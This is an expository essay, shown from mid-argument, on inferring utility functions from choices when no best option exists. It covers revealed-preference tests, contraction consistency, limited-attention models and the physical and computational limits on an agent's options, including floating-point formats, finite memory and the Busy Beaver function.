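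The peak could still be the better explanation. If an objector proposed it in advance and the agent then picked exactly 0.99 on ten separate occasions, that would be good evidence for the peak over a loose stopping rule, because the prediction could easily have failed. Fitting a peak to a single pick afterwards doesn't provide that kind of evidence. Narrower stopping rules, such as always naming the first two-digit decimal within the margin, could also explain the ten picks. Choices from smaller menus would help to separate these explanations.

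### How closely people maximise when there is a maximum

Real shoppers often violate GARP, so economists measure how badly. The usual measure, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It relaxes the test by counting a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the alternative was cheap enough. At an efficiency level of 0.95, the alternative must have cost no more than 95 per cent of what the shopper spent.

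The index is the highest level at which the record passes. In the two purchases that Lanier and colleagues describe, the shopper each time spent 5 on one bundle when the other cost 4. The contradiction disappears once we lower the level to 4/5, so her index is 0.8.

There may be no highest level at which a record passes, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines the index as a supremum. Suppose a shopper buys x when y costs exactly the same, and later buys y when x is cheaper. This violates GARP, but at any level below 1 the first purchase no longer counts as evidence, so the record passes and her index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that a perfect score hides a violation in such cases.

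*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used the index in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. A line on the screen showed the possible divisions, and its slope set the price of points in one account in terms of the other. At the end, the computer selected one decision and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal probability, at €0.25 a point.

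The average index was 0.881, so the researchers would have had to shrink budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's violations. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those subjects faced a harder test, with 50 decisions. Among the Dutch subjects, Choi and colleagues found lower scores for people with low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), people with less education (2.6), women (2.4) and older people (5.1).

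Households were also 15 to 19 per cent wealthier when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index. This relationship held after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences between households. It suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, although a correlation can't establish that consistent choices made these households richer.

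All the budgets in this experiment were compact. As Choi and colleagues describe in their appendix, each line met both axes at 100 points or fewer, and subjects could choose its endpoints. Any continuous utility function therefore had a maximum on every line. The results show that people come fairly close to maximising some function when a best option exists, but we can't infer from them what the same people would do without one.

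Even where a maximum exists, a high score doesn't show that the fitted function is the person's own. Choi and colleagues note that people may use a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem. If their choices then satisfy GARP, the "revealed" ranking may not be their true one. For example, someone who puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score, because these choices maximise the points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so this person often buys the more expensive points for no benefit. Only 29 of the subjects almost always put every point in the same account.

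To detect this kind of mistake, the researchers combined each person's choices with a copy that swaps the two accounts. Someone who cares only about the payoffs should be just as consistent on the combined record, but the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Lanier and colleagues show what else an observer must assume to recover a true utility function from choices that don't maximise it. They start with the money a trader could extract from the shopper. In their example, the trader sells her the bundle she wants on each occasion and buys the other one, making 1 each time and 2 in total. They take her utility to be the value of the goods minus what she spends, and prove that the trader's total equals the least utility she could have wasted across all well-behaved ways of valuing the goods. Allen and Rehbeck, who introduced this measure of waste, interpret it as measuring satisficing.

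The function that minimises the waste is a natural guess at what the shopper wants. Lanier and colleagues prove that this guess approaches her true function as purchases accumulate, if she is maximising but the prices she has in mind are wrong and follow the same distribution as the real ones. This could happen if she relied on old price lists. Both purchases in their example make sense if she mixed up the two price lists, because she would have thought that each bundle she bought cost 4 and the other cost 5. If she knew the prices but stopped looking while she could still afford a better bundle, the result gives no assurance that the recovered function is hers.

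## Choices from large and small sets of options compared

Suppose the agent in the basic example picks 0.99 from the full menu, and an observer then offers it only 0.99 and 0.995. If the agent takes 0.995 and isn't indifferent between the two, no utility function fits both choices, with or without a maximum. So if an objector replaced U with another function to explain the first choice, the second choice doesn't maximize that function either.

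### Choice functions and contraction consistency

A *choice function* records what an agent chooses from each menu in some collection. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) use a version that assigns each menu a non-empty list of chosen options. The list can include several options if the agent would take any of them equally willingly, and the agent rejects the rest of the menu. A utility function rationalises these choices if, on every menu, the chosen options all have the same utility and each rejected option has less.

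*Contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, is a condition on choice functions. It requires an agent that chooses an option from a large set to choose it also from any subset that contains it. Similarly, the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in her own country. Any agent that maximises a fixed utility function meets this condition, because an option with the highest utility in the large set also has the highest utility in any subset that contains it.

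Satisfying contraction consistency doesn't guarantee that a utility function fits an agent's choices. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives the example of an agent that chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. None of these menus contains another, so contraction consistency holds trivially, but no utility function can rank the options this way.

The condition that guarantees that a complete and transitive ranking fits an agent's choices depends on which menus the observer has seen. Bossert and Suzumura trace the main results. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow considered choices from all finite sets. For these, the *weak axiom of revealed preference* is enough: if an agent ever chooses x and rejects y, it never chooses y from a menu that includes x. Sen showed in 1971 that the axiom is still enough if the menus include all sets of two and three options. Marcel Richter studied arbitrary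 collections of menus in 1966. For these, such a ranking exists if and only if the choices contain no cycles of the kind that GARP excludes for purchases.

If a utility function fits all of an agent's choices, those choices satisfy contraction consistency, so a single violation shows that no utility function fits them all.

### Why no utility function fits

Suppose the agent takes only the option with the higher utility under U from every pair in the basic example. From the full menu, it picks some number x.

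1. Some number y on the menu has a higher utility than x. If x is below 1, we can let y be (1 + x)/2. If x is 1, any other number will do.
2. When the agent can choose only between x and y, it takes y and rejects x.
3. The agent therefore chooses x from the full menu but rejects it from a smaller menu that contains it. This violates contraction consistency.
4. Now suppose that some function V rationalises both choices. Since the agent chose x when y was available, V(x) is at least V(y). Since it took y from the pair and rejected x, V(y) is greater than V(x). These can't both be true.

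The proof assumes nothing about V, which need not be continuous or bounded. It also works for every x, so the agent couldn't have avoided the problem by picking a different number.

An observer doesn't need to see every pair. The two choices at the start of this section are enough, as we can check with U and the functions that we fitted to a pick of 0.99 earlier:

| Function | Fits 0.99 from the full menu? | Fits 0.995 from the pair? |
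|---|---|---|
| U | no | yes |
| U, but with U(0.99) raised to 2 | yes | no |
| Spike at 0.99 | yes | no |
| Peak at 0.99 | yes | no |
| Plateau from 0.99 | yes | only as a tie |

The plateau shows why it matters that the agent *rejects* 0.99. If we allowed ties, a function that treats all the options alike would fit these choices too. Dean points out that in practice we see only the option a person takes, but the observer can test for a tie by adding a small bonus to the option not taken. Suppose the agent likes money and takes 0.995 even when 0.99 comes with an extra cent. Then it ranks 0.995 at least as high as 0.99 with the cent, which it ranks above 0.99 alone.

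The objector might reply that the agent's tastes changed between the two choices. To check this, the observer can offer the pair both before and after the full menu. If the agent takes 0.995 both times, the objector would have to claim that its tastes changed and then changed back.

Offering the pair first also helps with agents that try to justify their past choices. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, describe Bob, who pays $100 for a basketball ticket and drives to the game through a snowstorm, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. He exaggerates his enthusiasm for basketball to avoid admitting that buying the ticket was a mistake. An agent like Bob that had just picked 0.99 from the full menu might pick it again from the pair. This would look like evidence for the peak, but the agent might have taken 0.995 if offered the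 pair first.

### What the two choices refute

Together, the two choices show that the agent doesn't maximise one fixed utility function on every menu, but they don't show that its true utility function differs from U. The pick of 0.99 counts against U only if we assume that the agent maximises on the full menu. If we assume that it also maximises on the pair, the choice of 0.995 counts against every function that fits the pick of 0.99.

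The objector could argue that the peak is still a better description because it fits the full menu and nearly all the pairs. The peak and U would disagree about only one in 5,000 randomly drawn pairs of numbers below 1, those in which the larger number is above 0.99 and is further from 0.99 than the smaller one is. This is a good reason to test pairs near the top of the range. If the agent takes the larger number in those pairs too, its choices from pairs follow U and not the peak, however rare such pairs are in a random sample.

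U explains both choices if the agent uses a stopping rule, such as a margin of 0.01, only when there is no best option. Only premise 2, which says that agents always maximise, rules out this explanation.

### How choice theory avoids the problem

Choice theorists usually avoid this case by restricting the menus they consider. In the slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean considers an agent who chooses from every menu within a finite set of alternatives. One of his main theorems is that a utility function fits these choices if and only if they satisfy contraction consistency and a companion condition about ties. He treats the finite set as a limitation of the theorem and goes on to ask what happens without it.

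Restricting the theory to finite menus doesn't help the objector. If our agent takes the best option under U from every finite menu, its choices satisfy Arrow's condition. An economist who inferred its ranking from those choices would get the ranking given by U, which has no top option on the full menu. So the standard method of revealed preference, applied to the finite menus it was designed for, can yield a utility function with no maximum.

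Other theorists allow infinite menus but require them to be compact. Mukherji (1977), in *The Existence of Choice Functions*, counts a choice function as existing only if every non-empty compact set of alternatives has a best element. Part of the analysis assumes that for any option, the options at least as good as it form a closed set. U violates this assumption, because the options at least as good as 0.5 are the numbers from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Removing t = 1 from the menu would fix this, but the menu would then not be compact.

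Eyster and colleagues restrict their theory to decisions where the relevant maxima exist, which they can guarantee by assuming continuous utilities and compact sets. The restriction is practical, because they measure a person's regret by how far her actions fall short of the best available ones.

*An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Freer and Martinelli, 2021) gives a test that works without these restrictions and applies to any non-empty menus, finite or infinite. However, choices can pass this test even when no utility function represents the ranking behind them. Our agent fails this test too, because it chose 0.99 when 0.995 was available and then rejected 0.99 in favour of 0.995.

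A theorist could also let the choice function assign an empty list to some menus. The function would then list the larger number for each pair of numbers below 1 and nothing for the full menu. U would rationalise this function, since U has no maximiser on the full menu. Contraction consistency would also hold, because nothing is chosen from the full menu that could then be rejected from a pair. But this function omits the agent's actual choice of 0.99 from the full menu.

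These restrictions define which choices a theory covers. They are not evidence about the utility function of an agent facing one of the excluded menus.

### Letting utility depend on the menu

An objector can still say that the agent maximises on every menu if its utility function can change with the menu. The agent could have the utility function with the peak when it chooses from the full menu, and U when it chooses from the pair.

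Sometimes an agent has a reason to value an option differently on different menus. A polite guest may take the medium slice from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, but the small slice when only the small and medium ones are left. Her choices violate contraction consistency, but they make sense if she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice. Bossert and Suzumura also describe evidence that people are more likely to choose an option when they see it as the status quo. But the agent in the basic example cares only about getting a number close to 1, so it has no similar reason to like 0.99 better when 0.995 and 0.999 are both available.

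The drawback of this approach is that it can explain any choice, because we could fit a new spike to each one. Bossert and Suzumura note that the hypothesis that people maximise has no implications for behaviour if preferences can vary arbitrarily with the menu.

To get a prediction, we have to say *how* utility depends on the menu. For example, suppose the agent's function is U on any menu where U has a maximum. On a menu S where it doesn't, let s be the supremum of U and let the agent's function be

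V_S(t) = the smaller of U(t) and s − 0.01.

On the full menu, every number from 0.99 up to but not including 1 now has the highest utility, 0.99, so the agent maximises V_S by picking any of them. It still picks 0.995 from the pair.

This function fits both choices, but it just restates the stopping rule as part of the utility function. The 0.01 is the margin for a near-optimal choice, and we need U to calculate V_S. On the full menu, V_S gives 0.99 and 0.995 the same value, so we still need U to determine which would please the agent more.

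### Setting the pairs aside

The objector can instead keep the peaked function as the agent's only utility function and treat the agent's choices from pairs as mistakes. But choices from pairs are usually the best evidence we have about preferences. Bossert and Suzumura quote Arrow's remark that the intuitive justification for the weak axiom comes from "implied consideration of two-element sets". They also quote Sen's argument that if we treat the weak axiom as an assumption about people's preferences, we have no reason to apply it only to the choices we see in markets.

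An agent choosing between two options makes only one comparison, while an agent choosing from the full menu could go on comparing options forever. If one of the two choices was a mistake, it is therefore more likely to be the one from the full menu. To dismiss the choice from the pair, the objector would need independent evidence that the agent was confused about it, such as evidence that it misread a number. Dismissing that choice because it conflicts with a peaked utility function would assume that the agent's true function has a peak, which is what the objector is trying to show.

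### Maximising over the options the agent considers

The third way to keep a utility model is to say that the agent maximises U over a small part of the menu. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies such agents. For example, someone might look only at the first page of search results and pick the best item on it, even if she would prefer one on the second page.

Without further assumptions, this approach can also explain any choice, since we can always say that the agent ignored every other option. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has an *attention filter*, meaning that removing an option it doesn't consider doesn't change which others it considers. Many simple rules have this property, including "consider the first N available options in a fixed order".

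An observer can then infer a preference whenever removing an unchosen option changes the choice. Suppose an agent chooses x, but chooses something else once y is removed. The agent must have considered y, because otherwise removing it would have made no difference. Since the agent considered y and still chose x, it prefers x to y.

Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate this with a supermarket customer who looks only at the first aisle. She likes product x better than product y, but both come in big boxes that can't share an aisle, and the shop puts y in the first aisle whenever it has any. When the shop has only x and y, she takes y. When it also has products z and t, the first aisle holds y and z, and she takes z. If y sells out, x takes its place and she takes x. If z then sells out too, t joins x in the aisle and she takes t. The change in her choice when y sells out shows that she prefers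 z to y, and the change when z sells out shows that she prefers x to z. So she prefers x to y, although she never buys x when y is in the shop.

To apply the same idea to the basic example, suppose numbers occur to the agent in the order 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.995, 0.999, and it considers the first three that are available. On the full menu it considers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and takes 0.99. From the pair it considers both numbers and takes 0.995. Each time, it maximises U over the numbers it considers. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove their theorems only for finite sets of alternatives, but this rule also works on the infinite full menu, because U always has a maximum on three numbers.

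The supermarket example might seem to help the objector, because it shows that a choice from a pair can mislead us. Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss agents that never choose their favourite option from a pair. Such an agent chooses z from x, y and z, but chooses x from x and z, and y from y and z. This could happen if z is hard to find and the agent searches for it only when it can't easily decide between x and y. The objector could say that 0.99 is like z, the agent's real favourite, which it found on the full menu but overlooked in the pair.

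To rule this out, we only need to assume that the agent considers both options whenever it has two. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that its choices then reveal its preferences completely. This is a weak assumption about an agent that has just been asked to choose between two numbers. If the agent maximises over the options it considers, its choices therefore show that it prefers 0.995 to 0.99, and that its true ranking of the whole menu is the one given by U, which has no top option.

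Some experimental evidence supports taking attention into account. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment that fixed in advance what the options were worth to participants. Preferences estimated from their choices could be substantially wrong because participants paid much more attention to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. Participants neglected attributes rather than whole options, so the experiment supports the general point about attention more than this particular model.

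The limited-attention model also has a weakness. An agent that understands the rules of the basic example knows that it could name 0.995, even if it hasn't compared that number with the others, so we again need a stopping rule to explain why it stopped after three numbers.

### Predictions for new menus

We can compare these approaches by asking what each one predicts for menus that the observer hasn't tried yet:

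| Model | Only 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 | Full menu without 0.5 | All numbers above 0 and below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility varies freely with the menu | anything | anything | anything |
| V_S where U has no maximum, otherwise U | 0.999 | at least 0.99 but less than 1 | at least 0.49 |
| Peak at 0.99, ignoring the pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | no best option |
| U over the first three numbers considered | 0.999 | 0.995 | the largest of the three it considers |

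Removing 0.5 from the menu is a sharp test of the limited-attention model. If the model is right, the agent will then consider 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, and switch from 0.99 to 0.995. It would be surprising if removing a number the agent never wanted improved its choice, so this switch would be good evidence for the model.

The last menu is a problem for the objector because the peak has no maximum on it, although it has one on the original menu. The peak gives higher utility to numbers closer to 0.99, so for any number below 0.5 there is a larger one, also below 0.5, with higher utility. If the agent picks 0.49 from this menu, the objector's own argument implies that the peak wasn't the agent's true utility function either.

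A utility function has a maximum on every possible menu only if there is no endless series of options, each better than the last. One such function rounds every number below 1 down to two decimal places and gives 1 a utility of 0. It has only finitely many values, so it has a maximum on any menu, and it is consistent with an agent picking 0.99 from the full menu. But it ranks 0.99 and 0.995 equally, so an agent that chooses 0.995 over 0.99 plus a cent doesn't have this utility function.

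## Physical limits on the options of a real agent

Only an infinite menu can lack a best option, so a simple reply to the basic example is that no real agent faces such a menu. When someone posed the example on LessWrong, one commenter answered that there are "no infinities in the real world". On this view, whatever t measures must run out somewhere, so the agent only has to find the limit. The questioner pointed out that the example needs only infinitely many options between 0 and 1, not large numbers.

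The commenter added that the universe, as far as we know, is finite and quantized, meaning that it changes only in steps of some smallest size. The commenter also argued that an agent that waits always risks not reaching a later time, and that it can include this risk in an ordinary expected utility calculation. The questioner replied with a case in which the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−t), but the utility of acting then is e^(2t). The expected utility of waiting until t is therefore e^t, which grows without limit.

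This example shows that risk doesn't always create a maximum. But it lets t grow without limit, so it doesn't address the claim that the universe is finite and quantized. If that claim is true, every agent has finitely many options and the puzzle never arises in practice. Physicists haven't established this, since they don't know whether space is infinite or whether time has a smallest unit. The reply would also work with the weaker claim that the agent itself can carry out only finitely many different acts or plans.

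### When risk and cost create a maximum

Suppose the utility of acting at time t is just t, and the chance of surviving until then is e^(−0.1t). We can compare this with the questioner's example:

| Time t | Utility t, survival chance e^(−0.1t) | Utility e^(2t), survival chance e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.03 | 148 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 22,026 |
| 15 | 3.35 | 3,269,017 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 485,165,195 |

The expected utility in the middle column peaks at t = 10. The survival chance falls at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time, while the utility grows at a rate of 1/t, which drops below 0.1 after t = 10. In the last column, the utility grows at a constant rate of 2 and the survival chance falls at a constant rate of 1, so waiting longer always increases the expected utility.

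If utility has an upper bound, a constant risk of losing the resource is enough to make some date best. In the timed example, where spending the resource on day n yields 1 − 1/2^n, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each night that the resource is lost. Day 6 is then the best day to plan to spend it, with a value of about 0.936, compared with 0.931 for day 5 and 0.934 for day 7. Much later dates are worth almost nothing because the resource will almost certainly be gone. But if the nightly risk falls quickly enough, there may again be no best date.

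Costs can have the same effect, as we saw when each halving took effort. Another commenter on the LessWrong question explained that economists usually assume each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last while costs rise faster and faster, so the consumer stops at a finite amount.

In all these cases, the agent still assigns the same utilities to outcomes. An agent that plans for day 6 would rather have the utility of day 7, but it won't risk the resource for another night to get it. Without that risk, it would wait longer.

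### The largest number below 1

Computers usually store numbers in a 64-bit format called *double precision*, which can represent only some of the numbers between 0 and 1. GNU's *Machine Epsilon*, part of a manual for the C programming language, gives the gap between 1 and the next number below it as 2^−53, so the largest available number below 1 is 1 − 2^−53, or about 0.99999999999999989. An agent that can answer only in this format has a best option in the basic example.

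The best option depends on the number format and on how the choice is set up. In the 32-bit format, it is 1 − 2^−24, or about 0.99999994. If the agent instead names r and receives 1 − r, as in Armstrong's offer, it can get far closer to 1, because double precision can represent positive numbers as small as 2^−1074.

A program can also miss the best number even though it exists. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and keeps replacing t with (1 + t)/2, which always gives a better option in exact arithmetic. After 52 steps it reaches 1 − 2^−53, the best option on its menu. The next step should give 1 − 2^−54, but the format can't represent that number, and the standard rounding rule turns it into exactly 1, the worst option.

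An agent that can choose its answer's format could give a description, such as "1 minus 1 over a googol". One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested naming the reciprocal of a number defined by a very fast-growing function. But if the agent must answer in N bits, it has at most 2^N possible answers under any fixed code, so one of them is best.

Limiting the number of *outcomes* would not guarantee a best option. Another commenter on the post describes an agent that names a number n and goes to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. There are only two outcomes, but if Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, naming n has an expected utility of 1 − 1/n, so a larger n is always better.

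In another comment, Wei Dai doubted that the 1 − r offer corresponds to any real problem. A reply described a program that gets utility 1 if it makes one paperclip and then turns itself off, and 0 otherwise. The program can never be certain that it made the paperclip, so it always has a reason to check again. If each check halves its remaining doubt, it faces the same choice as in the timed example, with checks in place of days. A real program would eventually run out of power or reach the limits of its sensors, so it would have a last useful check.

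### Counting with limited memory

Memory also limits how long a machine can wait before acting. A machine with 3 bits of memory has 2^3 = 8 possible states. If it is deterministic and gets no outside input, each state determines what it does and which state comes next. After at most eight steps it returns to an earlier state, and then repeats the same cycle.

Suppose this machine faces the timed example and changes state once a day. If it hasn't spent the resource by day 8, it never will, because on every later day it will be in a state where it has already waited. Its best policy is to count to day 8 and get 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996. A machine with N bits can spend the resource no later than day 2^N, which is day 1,024 for 10 bits.

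Outside input extends this limit. A machine that can read a calendar doesn't have to remember the date, and one that can flip a coin can wait longer on average. With 3 bits of memory, it can count consecutive heads and act when it gets eight in a row. If it flips once a day, this takes 510 days on average.

But randomness can also remove the maximum. A machine that acts each day with some small chance h needs no memory. In the timed example, lowering h always improves its expected utility unless h reaches 0. If the machine can set h to any value, it has infinitely many policies and no best one, however little memory it has. If it can use only a fair coin, a machine with eight states has a best policy, because there are finitely many ways to connect those states to heads and tails.

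Limited storage also makes the expected utility of some lotteries finite when it would otherwise be infinite. One commenter on Armstrong's post would answer Omega's natural-number offer by writing a 1, adding a 0 for each head and stopping at the first tail. With unlimited paper, this has an infinite expected value. If the paper has room for only 100 digits and the player stops when it is full, the expected value is about 1.8 × 10^69. The player would get far more by filling the paper with nines.

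### Armstrong's argument from naturalism

Armstrong makes a more general argument in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. He applies it to a Heaven and Hell deal like the one in "Trumped", where no number of days is best.

Armstrong imagines a person who spends an hour thinking about the deal. The person only has to decide what to do for the next hour, not settle on a number of days yet. The options might include rejecting all of God's offers, accepting until day N for some particular N, accepting today's offer and hoping for the best, or thinking for another hour. The list is finite because it contains only the options the person can consider in that time.

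Each of these interim decisions has an expected utility. Someone who knows they always put off hard choices should expect accepting even one offer to lead to an eternity in Hell, but someone who always keeps their resolutions can pick a large N and expect to stop there. Since the list is finite, at least one option has the highest expected utility.

The argument assumes naturalism, by which Armstrong means that the agent's decisions result from deterministic or random physical processes. The person's actions in this hour then determine how the rest of their life will go, or at least the probability of each way it could go, so they don't have to compare infinitely many numbers of days directly.

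Even if each hour has a best option, the person may never stop thinking. Armstrong acknowledges that if they plan only a second at a time, "think some more" will nearly always be the best interim decision. He proposes judging each interim decision by the utility it will ultimately lead to, so the person must account for the chance that they will keep postponing. This requires accurate self-knowledge, which a finite list of options doesn't provide.

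Even if an agent has finitely many options, one of them is best only if their expected utilities are well defined. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that is uncertain about its environment and treats every computable function as a hypothesis. He proves that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof relies on several assumptions, one of which he calls possibly "not-so-plausible". Such an agent couldn't rank even two policies by expected utility. This is a problem for the Heaven and Hell deal, where utility is unbounded, but not for the basic example.

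### The Busy Beaver function

Armstrong also describes the person as choosing between policies, or between agents the person could become. Simple policies end too soon, and policies too complicated for the person to carry out risk never ending. A policy of intermediate complexity gives the most utility the person can achieve. Armstrong connects this policy with the *Busy Beaver* function, which measures how long a program of a given size can run before it stops.

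The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962 for Turing machines, which are simple model computers. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states and an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step it reads one cell. Its state and the symbol in the cell determine whether it halts. If it doesn't halt, they also determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of zeros.

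The best machine with two states, A and B, has four instructions:

- In A, if the cell is 0, write 1, move right and enter B.
- In A, if the cell is 1, leave it, move left and enter B.
- In B, if the cell is 0, write 1, move left and enter A.
- In B, if the cell is 1, halt.

It halts on its sixth step, having written four 1s, and no other two-state machine that halts runs for longer. BB(n) always exists because there are finitely many machines of each size. As Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, calculates, there are (4n + 1)^(2n) of them:

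| States | Number of machines | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |

Among five-state machines with unlimited tape that accept one of God's offers at each step until they halt, the best would spend about 129,000 years in Hell before collecting its reward.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any given machine halts by running the machine for BB(n) steps. If it was still going after that, it would never stop. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no program can answer this question for all machines. Aaronson points out that an upper bound on BB(n) would work just as well, so no program can compute such a bound for every n either.

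Mathematicians can sometimes find a particular value. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Grouping equivalent machines together left 181,385,789 to classify as halting or not. General methods classified all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop.

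Larger machines can encode unsolved problems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A known 25-state machine searches for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one, so anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(748).

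An agent in the Heaven and Hell deal therefore can't rely on a general method for finding its best policy. If it picks a long-running program without proof that the program halts, it may stay in Hell forever. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to use a fast-growing computable function, such as the Ackermann function. This is safer, but for large enough programs it does worse than the best possible policy.

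These results apply to machines with a limited program but unlimited tape. An agent with only N bits of *total* memory and no outside input can wait at most 2^N steps. This limit is easy to calculate, and the agent can reach it by counting. A commenter on the LessWrong question makes the same distinction and adds that a computer that can build more memory will do so.

Real agents would run out of storage long before they reached most Busy Beaver limits. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* discusses a proof that BB(6) exceeds a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. He adds that this many grains of sand would fill about the same number of observable universes, because dividing such a number by the grains in one universe hardly changes it. A six-state machine that runs for that long also needs an unimaginably long tape, since a machine that uses only a few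 cells must soon either halt or repeat itself.

### What a smaller menu does for the objection

These limits create a maximum by shrinking the menu, while the utility function stays the same. An agent with utility function U has a best option on each of these machines:

| Limit on the agent | Best option |
|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 0.99 |
| 32-bit number format | 1 − 2^−24 |
| 64-bit number format | 1 − 2^−53 |
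| 3 bits of memory, in the timed example | day 8 |
| 10 bits of memory, in the timed example | day 1,024 |

An objector who fitted a peaked function to each choice would have to say that every hardware upgrade changed the agent's preferences. If we keep U instead, we can also predict what the agent will do after the next upgrade.

Physical limits therefore support the claim that a real agent's utility function has a maximum over the options it actually has, but they don't support the claim that U isn't its function. One commenter on Armstrong's post complains that appeals to storage or computing power only avoid the real problem. The complaint is unfair to Armstrong, who wants to know how a physical agent can choose at all, but it is a good reply to anyone who uses physical limits to argue that agents can't have functions like U.

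The limits also don't support premise 2, that what the agent does maximises its true utility function. An agent that can name any 64-bit number but picks 0.9 has failed to choose the best option available to it. The history of the five-state machines shows how hard the best option can be to find. The winner of a 1983 competition in Dortmund ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps, about 350 times as long, and nobody proved that it was the best until the 2020s. Someone who used the Dortmund machine to decide when to leave Hell would have stopped after 134,467 steps because they didn't know of a better machine, and it would be a mistake to infer that they liked this number best.

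The objector could apply premise 2 to programs instead of acts. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, associate each computer architecture with the finite set of programs it can run. They call an agent *bounded optimal* if its program does at least as well as any other in that set, given the environment and the time that computation takes. A bounded-optimal chess program may make a move that isn't the best on the board, because a program that always found the best move would take far too long.

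If we knew that an agent was bounded optimal, meaning that it ran the best program available for its machine, we could learn something about its utility function from its behaviour. But Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as a goal for designers, and their proof that it can be achieved covers only a simple class of machines. We can't assume that an agent meets this standard just because it acts. Even if it does, its utility function may have no maximum over a larger set of options.

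Armstrong emphasises that some agents do better than others in these situations, even with the same resources. His follow-up post, *Higher than the most high*, describes a contest in which the agent and a Mrs X each privately name an integer, and whoever names the higher one gets a utility of 1. Both want to win, but the one with more memory or a better algorithm can name a larger integer, so the difference between their integers is not evidence that their preferences differ.

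Armstrong also notes that the problem remains for God, or for any being capable of *hypercomputation*, meaning computation that no Turing machine can perform. Such a being has infinitely many options, so it can't avoid the problem by choosing the best of a finite list of policies. Aaronson's survey suggests that this depends on whether the size of the being's program is limited. If Turing machines could look up whether any ordinary machine halts, there would still be finitely many of these enhanced machines with n states, and they would have a Busy Beaver limit of their own. A being with this power would therefore have finitely many options if its program couldn't exceed some fixed size. Conversely, an agent with no limit on its program or memory faces the problem even without hypercomputation, because for every N it can follow the policy "stop on day N".

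## Agents with a written or learned objective

The objector infers an agent's utility function from its behaviour. If the agent is a program, anyone can also read its code to find the function it uses to score its options.

Suppose a programmer writes U from the basic example into a program. The program can't examine every number between 0 and 1, so it scores the numbers on an evenly spaced grid and outputs the one with the highest score. With a step of 0.1, it scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and outputs 0.9, because U(1) = 0. With a step of 0.01 it outputs 0.99, and with a step of 0.001 it outputs 0.999.

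The line of code that defines U is the same in all three versions, and only the step changed. An observer who sees only the outputs and fits a peaked function to each would infer three different utility functions. The observer could instead fit all three outputs with a single function that scores them equally, but the program gives them different scores.

The objector might reply that a line of code doesn't become the program's true utility function just because a programmer labelled it "utility". Perhaps the true function depends on the whole program, including the grid. We can test this by changing the two parts separately. Let the second objective be 1 minus the distance from 1/3, which has a maximum at 1/3:

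| Objective in the code | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 | Step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 minus the distance from 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.333 |

Two objectives and three step sizes explain all six outputs and predict that a step of 0.0001 will give 0.9999 and 0.3333. Six separate peaks would explain the same outputs, but they wouldn't predict the results on a finer grid. The observer's mistake doesn't depend on U's lack of a maximum, because the objective in the second row has a maximum and the observer still puts it in the wrong place each time.

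Each output in the first row does maximise a function over the numbers on the grid, but that function is U.

### Planners and rewards

The output 0.9 doesn't reveal the step either, since steps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 all lead to it. An observer who sees only behaviour must infer both what the agent is after and how it pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for an observer watching a human.

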